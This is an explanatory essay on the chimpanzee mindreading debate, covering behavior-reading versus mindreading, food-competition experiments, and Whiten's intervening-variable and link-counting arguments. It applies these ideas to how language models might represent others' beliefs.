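# Intervening-variable arguments from the chimpanzee mindreading debate, applied to language models

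## The chimpanzee experiments and two questions about mental states

Mindreading, in comparative psychology, means attributing mental states such as seeing, knowing or wanting to another individual in order to predict what it will do. Adult humans do this constantly, but psychologists and philosophers have disagreed since the late 1970s about whether chimpanzees do. Much of the evidence comes from a handful of experiments with small numbers of captive animals. One well-known argument in the debate concerns *intervening variables*, which are states that a theorist posits between inputs and outputs. Many inputs affect an intervening variable, and it in turn affects many outputs. The psychologist Andrew Whiten argued that one such variable, standing for what another animal has seen or knows, can give a simpler explanation than a separate rule for every situation. The same argument can be tried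 on language models because they also produce many different outputs from many different inputs.

### The 1978 question

The dispute goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind". They defined this as imputing mental states to oneself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody observes such states directly and because whoever infers them can use them to predict behavior. They wanted to know whether the chimpanzee imputes mental states at all, and left for later the question of how accurate or complete its theory might be.

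Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had taken part in laboratory tests for ten years. She watched four short videotapes of a human actor in a cage, struggling to reach bananas. In one tape the bananas hung from the ceiling, in another they lay outside the bars, in a third they lay outside the bars with a box in the way, and in the fourth they were behind a box full of heavy cement blocks. The trainer paused each tape near its end, gave Sarah two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, and left the room so that he could not reveal the answer. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Her three errors came on the first three trials of the cement block problem, and she got the other three right.

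Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah believed that the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. She was not just matching objects in the photograph to objects on the tape, since every object appeared in every scene. But she might have recognized a familiar sequence of events and picked the photograph that completed it. Or she might have picked what she would have done herself, which requires some grasp of the actor's purpose but not of what he knows. Premack and Woodruff conceded that the experiment could not decide among these explanations, and they proposed other experiments that might.

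The explanation by familiar sequences is an early case of what the later literature calls behavior-reading, which is predicting another individual's behavior from observable cues and regularities without representing its mental states. Fitzpatrick's *The Primate Mindreading Controversy* gives the example of a chimpanzee that learns from experience that a competitor is less likely to take food from behind certain kinds of objects. This chimpanzee can compete well for food with no idea that the competitor sees anything.

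Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, distinguished mindreading from behavior-reading using two imaginary chimpanzees, Al and Bert. Al judges that Bert can see a predator because it is daylight, Bert's eyes are open and nothing stands between them and the predator. If Al is a mindreader, he treats seeing as a further fact about Bert, which he infers from those conditions and which explains why Bert runs away. A behavior-reading Al would predict directly from the same conditions that Bert will run. Heyes pointed out that an animal without any concept of a mental state could still reason with abstract concepts, provided they were concepts of observable things, such as whether another animal is upright or lying on its back.

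### Begging from people who cannot see

For a while the experiments seemed to favor the skeptics. In *What Young Chimpanzees Know about Seeing*, Povinelli and Eddy (1996) let chimpanzees beg for food from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. The other might be wearing a blindfold or have a bucket over her head. An animal that understands seeing should beg from the person who can see it, but the chimpanzees begged from both about equally, even after repeated trials.

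The chimpanzees did pass the easiest version. When one person faced them and another had her back turned, they begged from the one facing them, according to the summary in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001; conspecifics are members of the same species). That success is weak evidence of anything mental, since the rule "beg from whoever is facing you" would produce it too. The failures are also hard to interpret. Hare and colleagues objected that the task depends on a human helpfully communicating about food that one individual could keep for itself. Chimpanzees almost never meet that situation among themselves; they compete for such food. A chimpanzee could therefore understand seeing and still fail because it didn't understand what the people were there for.

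### Competing for food

In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), Hare, Call and colleagues replaced the helpful humans with a rival. They put a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee in rooms on opposite sides of a middle room with two pieces of food. Dominants take whatever food they can see and reach. In the most relevant test, one piece lay in the open and the other lay on the subordinate's side of an opaque barrier, where only she could see it. If she understood what the dominant could see, she should go for the piece behind the barrier.

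Subordinates did take the hidden piece more often. Call (2001), in *Chimpanzee social cognition*, gives the result as significant at P < 0.01 with eight animals, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in a hundred. The experimenters had several controls against simpler explanations:

- The subordinate got a small head start, so that she had to choose before she saw where the dominant was going.
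- On some trials the dominant's door stayed shut until she had chosen, which removed any cue from the dominant's posture or movements.
- In a further test a transparent barrier took the place of the opaque one. If subordinates merely liked food behind barriers, the preference should have survived. It disappeared: the difference between the two pieces was no longer significant, with ten animals.

Call puts particular weight on the transparent barrier because these chimpanzees had never competed around one, so they had no chance to learn a rule about it in that setting.

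Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, only partly replicated the result in another laboratory. They repeated the opaque-barrier test with seven animals, six of which were subordinates. By the end of a trial the subordinates again had the hidden piece more often than the visible one. But they showed no overall preference in which piece they reached for first. Three leaned toward the hidden food and three toward the visible food. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli argued that only the first choice bears on the question, because a dominant that takes the visible piece and walks away will leave the hidden one behind, whatever the subordinate understands. In later experiments, even the animals that tended to approach the hidden food first did not distinguish barriers that blocked the rival's view from barriers that did not.

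This objection is serious, but it does not fully refute the original finding. Hare and colleagues also recorded first approaches and reported the same preference in them, though the two experimenters agreed after each trial on what the first approach had been, and there was no video for anyone else to check. The replication used a smaller arena with the food closer together, partly because an early draft of the original paper had given the wrong distance. Both groups tested fewer than a dozen animals.

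The 2001 study tested whether subordinates took account of what a dominant had seen earlier. Two opaque barriers now stood in the middle room, with one piece of food on the subordinate's side of one of them. The subordinate always watched the experimenter hide the food. The dominant watched in some conditions but not others, and the subordinate could tell which because she could see whether the dominant's door was open. Nine subordinates took part in the main experiment, in 33 pairings with dominants, and each pair completed four trials of every condition. In a second experiment, with eight subordinates, a dominant watched the hiding, and the experimenters then either left her in place or replaced her with another who had not seen it. They showed the subordinate which of the two she now faced.

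| What the dominant had seen | Comparison | Subordinates that got more food than in the comparison | Subordinates that held back less than in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed: nothing, because her door was closed | A dominant who watched the hiding | 8 of 8 (P < 0.01) | 8 of 8 (P < 0.01) |
| Misinformed: the hiding, but not a later move to the other barrier | A dominant who watched both | 8 of 8 (P < 0.01) | 6 of 7 (P = 0.109) |
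| Switched: nothing, because she arrived after the hiding | The dominant who had watched | 7 of 7 (P < 0.01) | 5 of 6 (not significant) |

The counts leave out animals that scored the same in both conditions. Every subordinate that obtained different amounts of food in the two conditions got more against the rival who lacked the information.

Several simpler explanations fail here. Subordinates could not react to the dominant's behavior when they made their choice, because the dominant's door was closed. Their performance did not change over the four sessions, which counts against learning during the experiment. Fear of a dominant who had watched the hiding could explain the uninformed condition, but not the misinformed one, since the dominant watched the hiding in both that condition and its comparison, and subordinates still behaved differently. Switching rivals also ruled out a response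 to a particular order of doors opening and closing, since that order was the same whether or not the rival changed.

In a third experiment, the subordinate had to choose between two hidden pieces of food, and the dominant had seen only one of them being hidden. Subordinates did not choose consistently. Hare and colleagues attributed this to the changed nature of the competition rather than to a lack of understanding.

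The last column of the table deserves more attention than it gets. Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, pointed out that a dominant who knows where the food is will probably reach it faster and leave less for the subordinate, even if the subordinate doesn't represent what the dominant knows. This problem affects the amount of food obtained, the measure with the strongest evidence. Whether a subordinate holds back is a better measure of what she expects, but it differed significantly only in the uninformed condition.

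Call and Tomasello (2008) were confident that chimpanzees understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, but saw no evidence yet that chimpanzees understand false beliefs. Skeptics replied that no experiment of this design could distinguish mindreading from behavior-reading, because a subordinate chimpanzee can only work out what a rival has seen from cues that she could also use directly to predict the rival's behavior.

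### Whose mental states?

The phrase "attributing mental states to chimpanzees" is ambiguous, because either the chimpanzee or the scientist may be doing the attributing. Premack clearly meant the chimpanzee. In his later gloss on the 1978 question, quoted in *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001), he asks whether the ape attributes states of mind "to the other one" and uses them to predict behavior. That question is about *second-order* states, which are states about someone's mental state, such as thinking that a rival has seen the food. A separate question is whether an observer should attribute *first-order* states to the chimpanzee itself. These are states about the world, such as believing that the food is behind the left barrier, or wanting it.

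An anecdote that Call retells shows that one question can be answered without answering the other. A juvenile chimpanzee wanted to nurse, but his mother kept refusing him and went on grooming an adult male. The juvenile then screamed and gestured as if an adolescent nearby had attacked him, which had not happened. Perhaps he had only formed an association between screaming and getting to the nipple. Perhaps he knew that his mother comforts him when someone threatens him, and that he can nurse while she does. Or perhaps he knew that his screams would make her *believe* in an attack. Someone who accepts the second explanation credits him with knowledge and a goal, but leaves open whether he represents her mind.

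Both questions also arise for language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large system of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To produce writing, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In the first stage of training, an algorithm works through an enormous collection of text and repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers slightly, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, and tasks whose results a computer can check. While the model processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers with access to the network can record these. They can also intervene causally on the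 model by changing chosen activations while it runs and observing how its output changes. They can't intervene as precisely on a chimpanzee during a food competition.

Suppose a language model is given a story in which Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out, Ben moves them to a coat pocket, and Anna comes back to fetch them. The model continues the story by having Anna open the drawer. The second-order question is whether some state inside the model represents where Anna thinks the keys are, or whether the model produces "drawer" from cues in the wording, such as the mention of the drawer next to Anna's name. The first-order question is whether the model has any beliefs or goals of its own. A researcher might find a state that tracks Anna's belief and still deny that the model believes anything. Another might credit the model with beliefs about geography but think it predicts Anna's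 action from cues alone.

In the chimpanzee debate, the first-order question is rarely disputed. Some strict behaviorists would object, but most skeptics about mindreading accept that the subordinate wants the food and knows where it is. They deny only that she represents what the dominant knows. For language models, however, the first-order question is as contested as the second-order one.

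## Whiten's argument that one variable is simpler than many rules

Whiten (1996), in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, began by questioning why experimenters usually treat behavior-reading and mindreading as rivals. He pointed out that a chimpanzee can observe only another animal's behavior and surroundings, so if it ever recognizes a state of mind, it must do so through those. Mindreading would then be a special kind of behavior-reading, and the question is when ordinary behavior-reading becomes mindreading.

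In a 1998 commentary on Heyes's review, Whiten recalled that the chapter set out four ways in which mindreading without language might differ from "mere" behavior-reading. He judged two of them relatively weak. One of the stronger two was *experience projection*, in which an animal uses its own mind to work out what another will do in given circumstances. The other was the intervening variable. In this sense, an animal is a mindreader if it sorts many different circumstances into a single state of the other individual and uses that state to make many different predictions.

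*A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading*, a short course note by Hoffman (2003), describes how the chapter reaches this idea. Whiten started with simple cases, such as a predator anticipating where its prey will run, and worked up to the recognition of deception. At every level he found that some behaviorist explanation could replace the mentalist one. People usually call the behaviorist explanation more economical in the simple cases, but in the complicated ones the network of stimuli and responses becomes so large that a mental state in the middle is the more economical way to represent it. Hoffman agreed with this conclusion but doubted that it answered Whiten's original question. If a behaviorist explanation is always available, the case for the mentalist one depends heavily on how much economy should count.

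### Thirst

The idea of an intervening variable comes from the psychology of learning. Verplanck and Hayes (1953) wrote in *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* that learning theorists were "in fair agreement" that a drive such as hunger or thirst is an intervening variable. An experimenter establishes the drive by depriving an animal of food or water for a set number of hours, then measures behavior that varies with the length of the deprivation, such as running, eating or pressing a bar.

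The American psychologist Neal Miller used thirst as an example in the 1950s. Withholding water from a rat, feeding it dry food, or injecting it with salt solution makes it thirsty. A thirsty rat drinks more, presses a bar faster to get water, and tolerates more of the bitter substance quinine before it refuses to drink. To describe all this without mentioning thirst, a psychologist would need nine statements, one for each pairing of a cause with an effect. Including thirst reduces the number to six, with three statements describing how the causes affect thirst and three describing how thirst affects behavior. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, refers to Whiten's own discussion of thirst when he draws a similar diagram for chimpanzees.

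The six statements are an adequate replacement only if the measures of thirst agree with one another, whatever the cause of the thirst. Miller did not assume this about drives. He wrote in 1955 about the shortcomings of food consumption as a measure of hunger, and in 1956 about the value of using a variety of measures. Any single measure can change for reasons unrelated to the drive. A drug that makes a rat clumsy will slow its bar-pressing without making it less thirsty, and a rat that has lost its sense of taste will tolerate quinine however little it wants to drink. Verplanck and Hayes also noted that recent studies of hungry and thirsty rats had not produced uniform results. So the diagram of thirst is a hypothesis about how the measures should behave, and it doesn't show that they always agreed.

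### Counting links

A *behavior rule* links one observable cue directly to one expected or chosen action. Covering every pairing of n inputs and m outputs takes n × m rules. A single variable needs one link from each input and one to each output, or n + m in all. Comparing explanations by these totals is *link counting*.

| Inputs | Outputs | Separate rules | Links through one variable |
|---|---|---|---|
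| 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 20 |

With n inputs and m outputs, the variable saves (n − 1)(m − 1) − 1 links. If there is only one input or only one output, this is −1, so the variable adds a link. With two of each there is a tie. After that the saving grows quickly, because each new input requires one link instead of m rules. If a psychologist discovers that a hot cage also makes rats thirsty, the theory that includes thirst needs one more link instead of three more rules.

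These totals assume that every input is linked to every output, which is true of thirst but not of everything. If an animal meets ten cues and each matters only for a different action, ten rules are enough, whereas putting a variable in the middle would take twenty links. So to apply link counting to an animal, we have to know which pairings of cue and action it can handle.

### What a single variable rules out

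Link counting ignores how strong each effect is. Once the strengths come in, there is a better reason to believe in thirst.

Suppose that each cause raises thirst by a fixed amount, and that each kind of behavior increases in proportion to thirst. The effect of any cause on any behavior is then the amount of thirst it produces multiplied by the effect of one unit of thirst on that behavior. Here are some invented numbers:

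| | Extra water drunk | Extra bar presses | Extra quinine tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry food | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Water deprivation | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Salt injection | 30 | 12 | 6 |

A single variable, thirst, fits this table if dry food produces one unit of it, deprivation two and the salt injection three, and each unit adds 10 to drinking, 4 to bar-pressing and 2 to quinine tolerance. Only five of these six numbers are free, because the unit of thirst is arbitrary. Doubling the three amounts of thirst and halving the three effects per unit would give the same table. Nine separate rules would need nine free numbers.

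A theory with fewer free numbers fits fewer tables, and this one fits only tables whose rows are proportional to one another. If the salt injection produced 20 extra bar presses instead of 12, the drinking and quinine entries would still correspond to three units of thirst, but the bar-pressing entry would correspond to five. No single amount of thirst would give that row, so the psychologist would have to add a second variable or a direct link from salt to bar-pressing.

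Nine separate rules could also produce the proportional table, but they could produce any other table just as easily. If the measurements turn out proportional, someone who believes there are only separate rules has to treat this as a coincidence. The thirst hypothesis predicts a proportional table, so measurements that weren't proportional would count against it.

The number of links and the number of free numbers do not always favor the same theory. With two causes and two kinds of behavior, both theories have four links. But the single-variable theory has three free numbers, while the theory with separate rules has four, so under the single-variable theory the second row must have the same ratio as the first. With only one cause or one kind of behavior, the single variable imposes no restriction, because it can fit any row or column of numbers.

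Real effects are rarely proportional to thirst, because a rat can drink only so much and press a bar only so fast. If every measure still rises with thirst, a weaker test is possible. All the measures should rank the causes in the same order, and two causes that lead to the same amount of drinking should also lead to the same amount of bar-pressing, at least while neither measure has reached its ceiling. Measurements also contain error, so researchers have to decide how large a departure from this pattern counts as failing the test. Sober (1998), in *Black box inference*, proposed a procedure for testing models with an intervening variable against models without one.

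### From the rat's thirst to the chimpanzee's head

The psychologist attributes thirst to the rat, which needs no concept of thirst itself. In Whiten's argument, an animal does the attributing. His 1998 diagram shows a hypothetical primate, Z, watching another individual, X. Z treats a variety of circumstances as equivalent and classes X as *knowing* something. Z can then use this classification to make predictions suited to different situations.

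For example, X might have watched someone hide food behind the left barrier, hidden it there herself, or walked past and seen it. In each case, Z classes her as knowing where the food is. Z can then predict that she will go straight to the left barrier if she is hungry, that she will not search on the right, and that she may try to lead a rival away. As with thirst, one variable links three circumstances to three predictions, which gives Z what Whiten calls "economy of representation".

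There are now two intervening variables. The first is X's knowledge, which Z posits between what happens to X and what X does. The second is Z's representation of that knowledge, which the scientist posits between what Z observes and what Z does. Whiten's claim is about the second, and describes how Z's mind might store its information about X. His claim doesn't follow from the fact that scientists find "knows" a convenient word for describing X.

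A psychologist's theory about rats is shorter if it has fewer links and easier to test if it has fewer free parameters. Neither advantage shows that an animal stores its information in the same compact way. For Z, economy has to mean that one arrangement is easier for a brain to learn, store or use.

Heyes had considered claims like this under the headings "simpler for them" and "simpler for us", and found neither convincing. Premack and Woodruff had suggested that the ape must be a mentalist because he is "not intelligent enough to be a behaviorist". Heyes replied that nobody had defined intelligence or simplicity well enough to make the comparison. An animal can use behavior rules without mastering behaviorist theory, since it can respond to cues without asking why they work. Even if mindreading were simpler, we would still need a reason to think that simpler processes are more likely in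 this part of nature. As for "simpler for us", how easy a theory is to understand depends partly on what the reader has studied.

Heyes also pointed out that simplicity can favor behavior rules over mindreading. A mindreader has an additional layer of representation, because it has concepts of mental states as well as the states themselves. Povinelli and Vonk later made a similar argument, that a mindreader needs the behavior rules too.

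Heyes is right that we can't tell how a brain works by counting links. Animals can learn many separate associations, and evolution did not necessarily produce the arrangement with the fewest links. Counting links also assumes that every link is equally hard to learn, but it may be much harder to learn that several different scenes all mean "she knows" than to learn that a dominant chimpanzee usually doesn't take food that is behind a barrier.

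But part of the economy does carry over, because a new cue requires less learning. Suppose that Z already has the variable and finds out that X can smell food through a thin box. Z can immediately make all the usual predictions about an individual that knows where the food is. If Z had only separate rules, it would have to learn from experience how smelling affects each of X's actions. An experimenter could look for this difference in what the two animals can do. Fitzpatrick interprets Whiten's argument in much the same way. In his view, mental concepts are valuable because an animal that has them can recognize what a new situation means for another's behavior, not because they reduce the amount of representation.

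Even success with a new cue wouldn't show what the variable stands for. According to Andrews (2005), Call uses "intervening variables" to mean the abstract concepts with which an ape organizes its behavior, and these may be categories of behavior. Z might stand for a category such as "has been close to the food with nothing in the way", which would include the scenes with the left barrier. If that category were linked to the same three predictions, it would save exactly as many links as "knows where the food is". Counting links can favor a single variable over many rules, but it can't show that the variable represents a mental state.

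### Testing both sides of the variable

In the 1998 commentary, Whiten explained what evidence his proposal requires. Heyes had recommended a method she called *triangulation*, which tests whether an animal's behavior persists when the observable cues change. For example, a chimpanzee might first learn to follow the advice of a trainer who put food in a container and ignore a trainer who was out of the room at the time. In the test, both trainers are present, but one has a bag over his head while the food goes in. An animal that responds to knowledge should prefer the trainer without the bag.

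Whiten agreed that such tests were important but thought this one covered only half of what was needed. It varies the circumstances that lead to knowledge, on the left of his diagram, but requires the same response each time. An animal that passes might have learned two or three separate rules that all lead to one action. He thought experimenters should therefore vary the right-hand side too, and check whether the animal uses the same state to predict different actions.

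The arithmetic supports him. With many inputs and a single output, there is always one fewer separate rule than there are links through a variable, so counting links can never favor the variable in a test of this kind.

Whiten's example of a better design was an early test of whether children can attribute false beliefs. The children heard about a boy called Maxi, who could use his belief either to deceive his sibling or to help his grandfather. A child who understood what Maxi believed should expect him to act differently in the two cases. Whiten accepted that even tests like this could never identify mindreading with certainty, and that one experiment would probably not be enough.

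The later food competition experiments of Hare and colleagues do not do very well by this standard. They vary the inputs, since an opaque barrier hides the food, or the dominant misses the hiding, or she misses a later move. But the subordinate always has to predict the same thing, whether the dominant will go for that piece of food. That takes three rules, or four links through a variable for what the dominant has seen, so anyone counting links in these experiments alone would have to choose the rules.

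An experiment with ravens comes closer. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) took as their criterion Whiten's proposal that an animal represents a mental state when it groups various causes and effects under "a common internal code". Ravens hide food and steal what others have hidden. When another raven could watch through an open window, the birds finished hiding their food sooner and went back less often to improve the hiding place. Bugnyar and colleagues then taught each bird to look through a peephole to find food that a person had hidden in the next room. In the final test, the windows were shut, one peephole was open, and a loudspeaker in the empty room next door played raven sounds.

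The birds had never hidden food next to an open peephole, yet they behaved as if a rival might be watching. Compared with trials with both the windows and the peepholes shut, the nine birds finished sooner (P = 0.012) and returned less often to improve the hiding place (P = 0.024). Two situations led to the same two changes in behavior, so counting links gives a tie, with four links whether or not there is an intervening variable. The evidence for a common code is that the birds extended both precautions to a situation that was new to them.

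Nine birds are too few to establish that the open peephole and the open window had the same effect. Bugnyar and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, but the difference in the time taken to finish hiding the food was fairly close to significance (P = 0.08). The birds as a group also did not reliably hide their food out of view of the open peephole. They made an average of 2.78 caches out of view and 1.78 within it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.297). Choosing a hidden spot would have been a third kind of behavior for the same variable to explain, and a particularly informative one, because it depends on exactly what a rival could see.

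### Tomasello and Call on patchy rules

Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, who had worked with Hare on the food competition experiments, made the best-known version of the complaint against behavior rules in 2006. In the passage that Fitzpatrick quotes, they concede that a skeptic can find some rule to explain each experiment, but they object that the rule has to be different each time and that most of the rules explain only one experiment. They add that there is rarely concrete evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn these rules. "This patchiness of coverage gives this kind of explanation a very ad hoc feeling", they write, and they find it more plausible that apes often do know what others can see.

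For the first experiment, a skeptic can propose the rule that dominants tend to leave food alone when an opaque barrier stands between it and their eyes. For the later ones, Fitzpatrick suggests the rule that dominants are less likely to go for hidden food if they were absent when it was put in that place. This second rule covers more than Tomasello and Call's complaint about patchy rules suggests. It explains three conditions from two experiments: those with uninformed, misinformed and switched dominants.

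Neither rule explains the results of an experiment that Melis and colleagues published in 2006. A chimpanzee could steal food from a person in a booth by reaching through either of two tunnels, one transparent and one opaque. The person could see both pieces of food, so the food's visibility gave no reason to prefer either tunnel. From the first trial, the chimpanzees preferred the opaque tunnel, which hid their reaching arm. They showed no such preference when the person put the food down and walked away. To explain this, the skeptic needs a new rule about the chimpanzee's own arm.

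That gives three rules for all these experiments. A general concept of seeing would need three links from the observable situations (the barrier, the absence and the tunnel) and two links to the predictions (that the dominant will leave the food, and that the person will not react in time). Three is fewer than five, so the rules are again simpler. The concept would be simpler only if experimenters also tested the remaining combinations of situation and prediction, and the chimpanzees passed.

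Fitzpatrick notes, however, that Tomasello and Call did not present their complaint as an argument from simplicity, and that they expressed doubts about such arguments in the same article. He thinks their strongest point is about missing experience, and like Call he illustrates it with the transparent barrier. A chimpanzee that understands seeing can work out that a rival will go for food behind such a barrier, whereas one that relies on learned regularities has no obvious reason to expect transparency to matter. The skeptic could say that the rule is innate, but it is hard to see how evolution would have produced it if the ancestors of chimpanzees seldom came across transparent barriers.

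This is a better argument than link counting, but it depends on facts about the animals' lives that are hard to establish. Even chimpanzees that had never competed around a transparent barrier might have learned something relevant from wire mesh, windows, or food only partly out of sight. The result is also in some doubt, because Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli's chimpanzees did not distinguish between the kinds of barrier.

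## Povinelli and Vonk's reply that a mindreader needs the behavior rules too

Tomasello and Call objected to explanations in which a chimpanzee relies on many separate rules. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, had already described a behavior-reader that is harder to dismiss, one that sorts what it observes into general categories and reasons from these to what others will do next. They argued that a mindreading chimpanzee would need all the same abilities plus concepts of mental states, so attributing mindreading to chimpanzees cannot make the explanation simpler. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024), Povinelli began his career as an enthusiast for chimpanzee theory of mind and became a skeptic after investigating how unstable the experimental evidence was.

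### Categories of behavior

Suppose a chimpanzee sees another purse his lips while his hair bristles. Povinelli and Vonk think she probably forms a concept of a "threat display" rather than storing every such episode separately, and that she expects a charge or a blow to follow. Such a category is a *behavioral abstraction*, which groups particular behaviors or situations by features an observer can see. Povinelli and Vonk hypothesize that chimpanzees form these categories, use them to predict what others will do, and adjust their own behavior accordingly.

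Povinelli and Vonk went into more detail in *We Don't Need a Microscope to Explore the Chimpanzee's Mind* (2004), and a book chapter with the same title followed in 2006. As Andrews describes it in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, the 2004 paper compares two psychological systems. The first, Sb, deals only with behavior. It has a database of specific behaviors and regularities abstracted from them, a network of statistical relationships among these entries, and an ability to use those relationships to calculate how another individual is likely to act. Some entries come from experience, while others may develop reliably without much of it. The second system, Sb+ms, is all of Sb plus an ability to reason about mental states.

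Povinelli and Vonk say everyone agrees that the chimpanzee's mind contains mental representations, which they call intervening variables, so their reply is not behaviorist. They also reject the usual skeptical story, in which chimpanzees manipulate one another by learning individual chains of stimulus and response. They accept Whiten's view that something stands between the cues and the responses, but disagree with him about what it represents. They think that representing categories of behavior may be enough.

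### Why nothing is saved

Povinelli and Vonk start from Whiten's own point that a chimpanzee can observe only another animal's behavior and surroundings. One of their examples is a subordinate male who covers his erect penis with his hand while watching a dominant male. The erection would give away his intention to mate. Whiten and Byrne had suggested that such partial hiding might rule out explanations that don't involve second-order states. But even if the subordinate understands that the dominant would otherwise see the erection, he can only work this out from something observable, such as which way the dominant is facing. If he also expects dominants facing that way to attack, he has a reason to cover himself whether or not he thinks about what the dominant sees.

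In the 2004 paper, Povinelli and Vonk wrote that inferring mental states "does not allow an organism to skip the step" of detecting categories of behavior and computing the regularities among them. Someone who believes chimpanzees read minds therefore has to posit both behavioral abstractions and representations of mental states, while the skeptic posits only the abstractions. The 2006 chapter, which Fitzpatrick quotes, adds that a system that reasons only about behavior is at least as parsimonious as one that makes all the same inferences and more.

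Povinelli and Vonk grant that someone could invent a dataset in which second-order mental states would be the economical explanation, citing an earlier paper by Whiten. They claim only that behavioral abstractions suffice for the data on actual chimpanzees. In the 2004 paper, they go further and allow that reasoning about mental states might help an animal respond well in fairly novel situations. As Fitzpatrick notes, they also never explicitly say that the more parsimonious explanation is more likely to be true. Other skeptics have been less careful. Burkart and Heschl, who got similar results from marmosets in a food competition experiment, concluded that the more parsimonious explanation was that the monkeys do not understand visual perspective.

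### Joe and Mary

Povinelli and Vonk apply their argument to the experiment in which Hare and colleagues replaced one dominant chimpanzee with another. Joe is their name for the dominant who watches the food being hidden. When the door reopens, the subordinate faces Mary, a dominant who did not watch. The two accounts of the subordinate's reasoning are as follows.

| | Mindreading subordinate | Behavior-reading subordinate |
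|---|---|---|
| While the experimenter hides the food | Joe is there and facing it | Joe is there and facing it |
| Inference about Joe | He sees it, so he knows where it is | None |
| When the door opens | This is Mary, who was not there | This is Mary, who was not there |
| Inference about Mary | She did not see it, so she does not know where it is | None |
| Prediction | Mary probably won't go for the food, because she doesn't know where it is | Mary probably won't go for the food, because animals that were absent at the hiding usually don't |
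| Action | Approach the food | Approach the food |

The behavior-reader's task is not trivial, because she has to remember which individual was present and connect that memory with the animal now in the doorway. So the switch was a useful control, but it rules out only a less intelligent animal than the one Povinelli and Vonk have in mind. Their rule also covers the misinformed dominant, because it depends on whether the rival was present when the food arrived in its *current* place.

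Povinelli and Vonk think further controls of this sort are hopeless, because "control will chase control with no end in sight". They consider the food competition experiments a poor test because they resemble chimpanzees' natural lives. Chimpanzees have the most experience with such situations and are most likely to have evolved special-purpose responses to them. Povinelli and Vonk preferred a test in which a chimpanzee would wear colored buckets and learn which color blocks her own view. By 2020 Povinelli thought his earlier optimism about experiments on higher-order thinking in animals needed "considerable dampening".

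Andrews objected that behavior rules can also explain children's answers. In the standard version of the Maxi story, Maxi puts his chocolate in a box, his mother moves it to a cupboard while he is out, and a child has to say where he will look. A child who says "in the box" may be relying on the regularity that people look for things where they left them, which she could have learned from her own searches. If such explanations always disqualify a result, no test of prediction could show that anyone has a theory of mind.

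Povinelli and Vonk can accept much of this, since they suspect that people also rely on Sb alone for a large part of their social lives. The case for mindreading in children also doesn't depend on one task. Andrews herself points out that children start to talk about mental states, and chimpanzees don't. So a skeptic can consistently accept mindreading in children and doubt it in chimpanzees, but should say what a chimpanzee could do that would be as strong evidence as a child's talk.

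### The reinterpretation hypothesis

Chimpanzees deceive one another, bear grudges and make up after fights, much as people do. In 2000, Povinelli, Jesse Bering and Steve Giambrone proposed an explanation of how they could do so without mindreading. The linguistics blog Language Log reproduces the relevant passages in *Povinelli et al. on "Reinterpretation"*. The three suggested that these behaviors evolved, and worked well, long before any animal could represent the mental states behind them. They suggested that the human lineage later added a system that redescribes the same behavior in terms of what others want, see and believe. Povinelli and Vonk call this the *reinterpretation hypothesis*. They compare the added system to echolocation in bats, which evolved alongside older abilities that bats still share with relatives that cannot echolocate.

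On this hypothesis, people and chimpanzees behave alike because both inherited the older system. People see minds behind the chimpanzee's behavior because the newer system automatically interprets behavior that way. The hypothesis also gives mental-state concepts a smaller role in human life than most people would expect. Povinelli, Bering and Giambrone thought these concepts sometimes prompt what we do, but often only supply a convenient description of it. For instance, someone might duck because of the way a man raises his arm, and only afterwards think that the man was furious.

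This reply to the argument from similar behavior to similar minds works. If one system shared by both species can produce the behavior by itself, the similarity doesn't show that they share a second one. But Povinelli and Vonk introduce the hypothesis by saying that we can "easily imagine" theory of mind evolving only in humans, and being able to imagine this is poor evidence that it happened.

Evolutionary simplicity doesn't settle the matter either. The primatologist Frans de Waal argued that when closely related species behave alike, it is simpler to suppose that they inherited one mechanism than that each evolved its own. Under the reinterpretation hypothesis, humans and chimpanzees also inherited one mechanism, the system for categorizing behavior. Mindreading evolved once on both views, which differ over whether this happened before or after the human and chimpanzee lineages separated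 about six million years ago.

### What a mindreader has to keep

The reinterpretation hypothesis also supports the claim that a mindreader needs the behavior rules. If mindreading evolved on top of an older system, mindreaders would have inherited that system's regularities along with its categories. Without that history, the claim is weaker, because a mindreader could need the categories without needing the regularities. The subordinate needs a category to recognize that Mary was absent when the experimenter hid the food. She also needs a regularity if she is to expect absent animals to leave the food alone without thinking about what they know. A mindreader still needs the category, but she might reach the same expectation without the regularity, by working out what an animal that doesn't know about the food would do.

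According to *simulation theory*, people predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the same position. Andrews notes that Povinelli and Vonk simply assume that the simulation theorists who deny that mindreading rests on behavioral regularities are wrong. One simulation theorist, Alvin Goldman, would say that simulation comes first and that people use it to build up their stock of regularities.

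This makes a large difference to link counting. Take the earlier example with three circumstances that lead X to know where the food is and three predictions about what she will do:

| Chimpanzee | Route from circumstances to predictions | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior-reader with separate rules | Directly, one rule for each pairing | 9 |
| Mindreader without those rules | Through "knows where the food is" | 6 |
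| Mindreader that also keeps the separate rules | Both routes | 15 |
| Behavior-reader with one broad category | Through the category | 6 |
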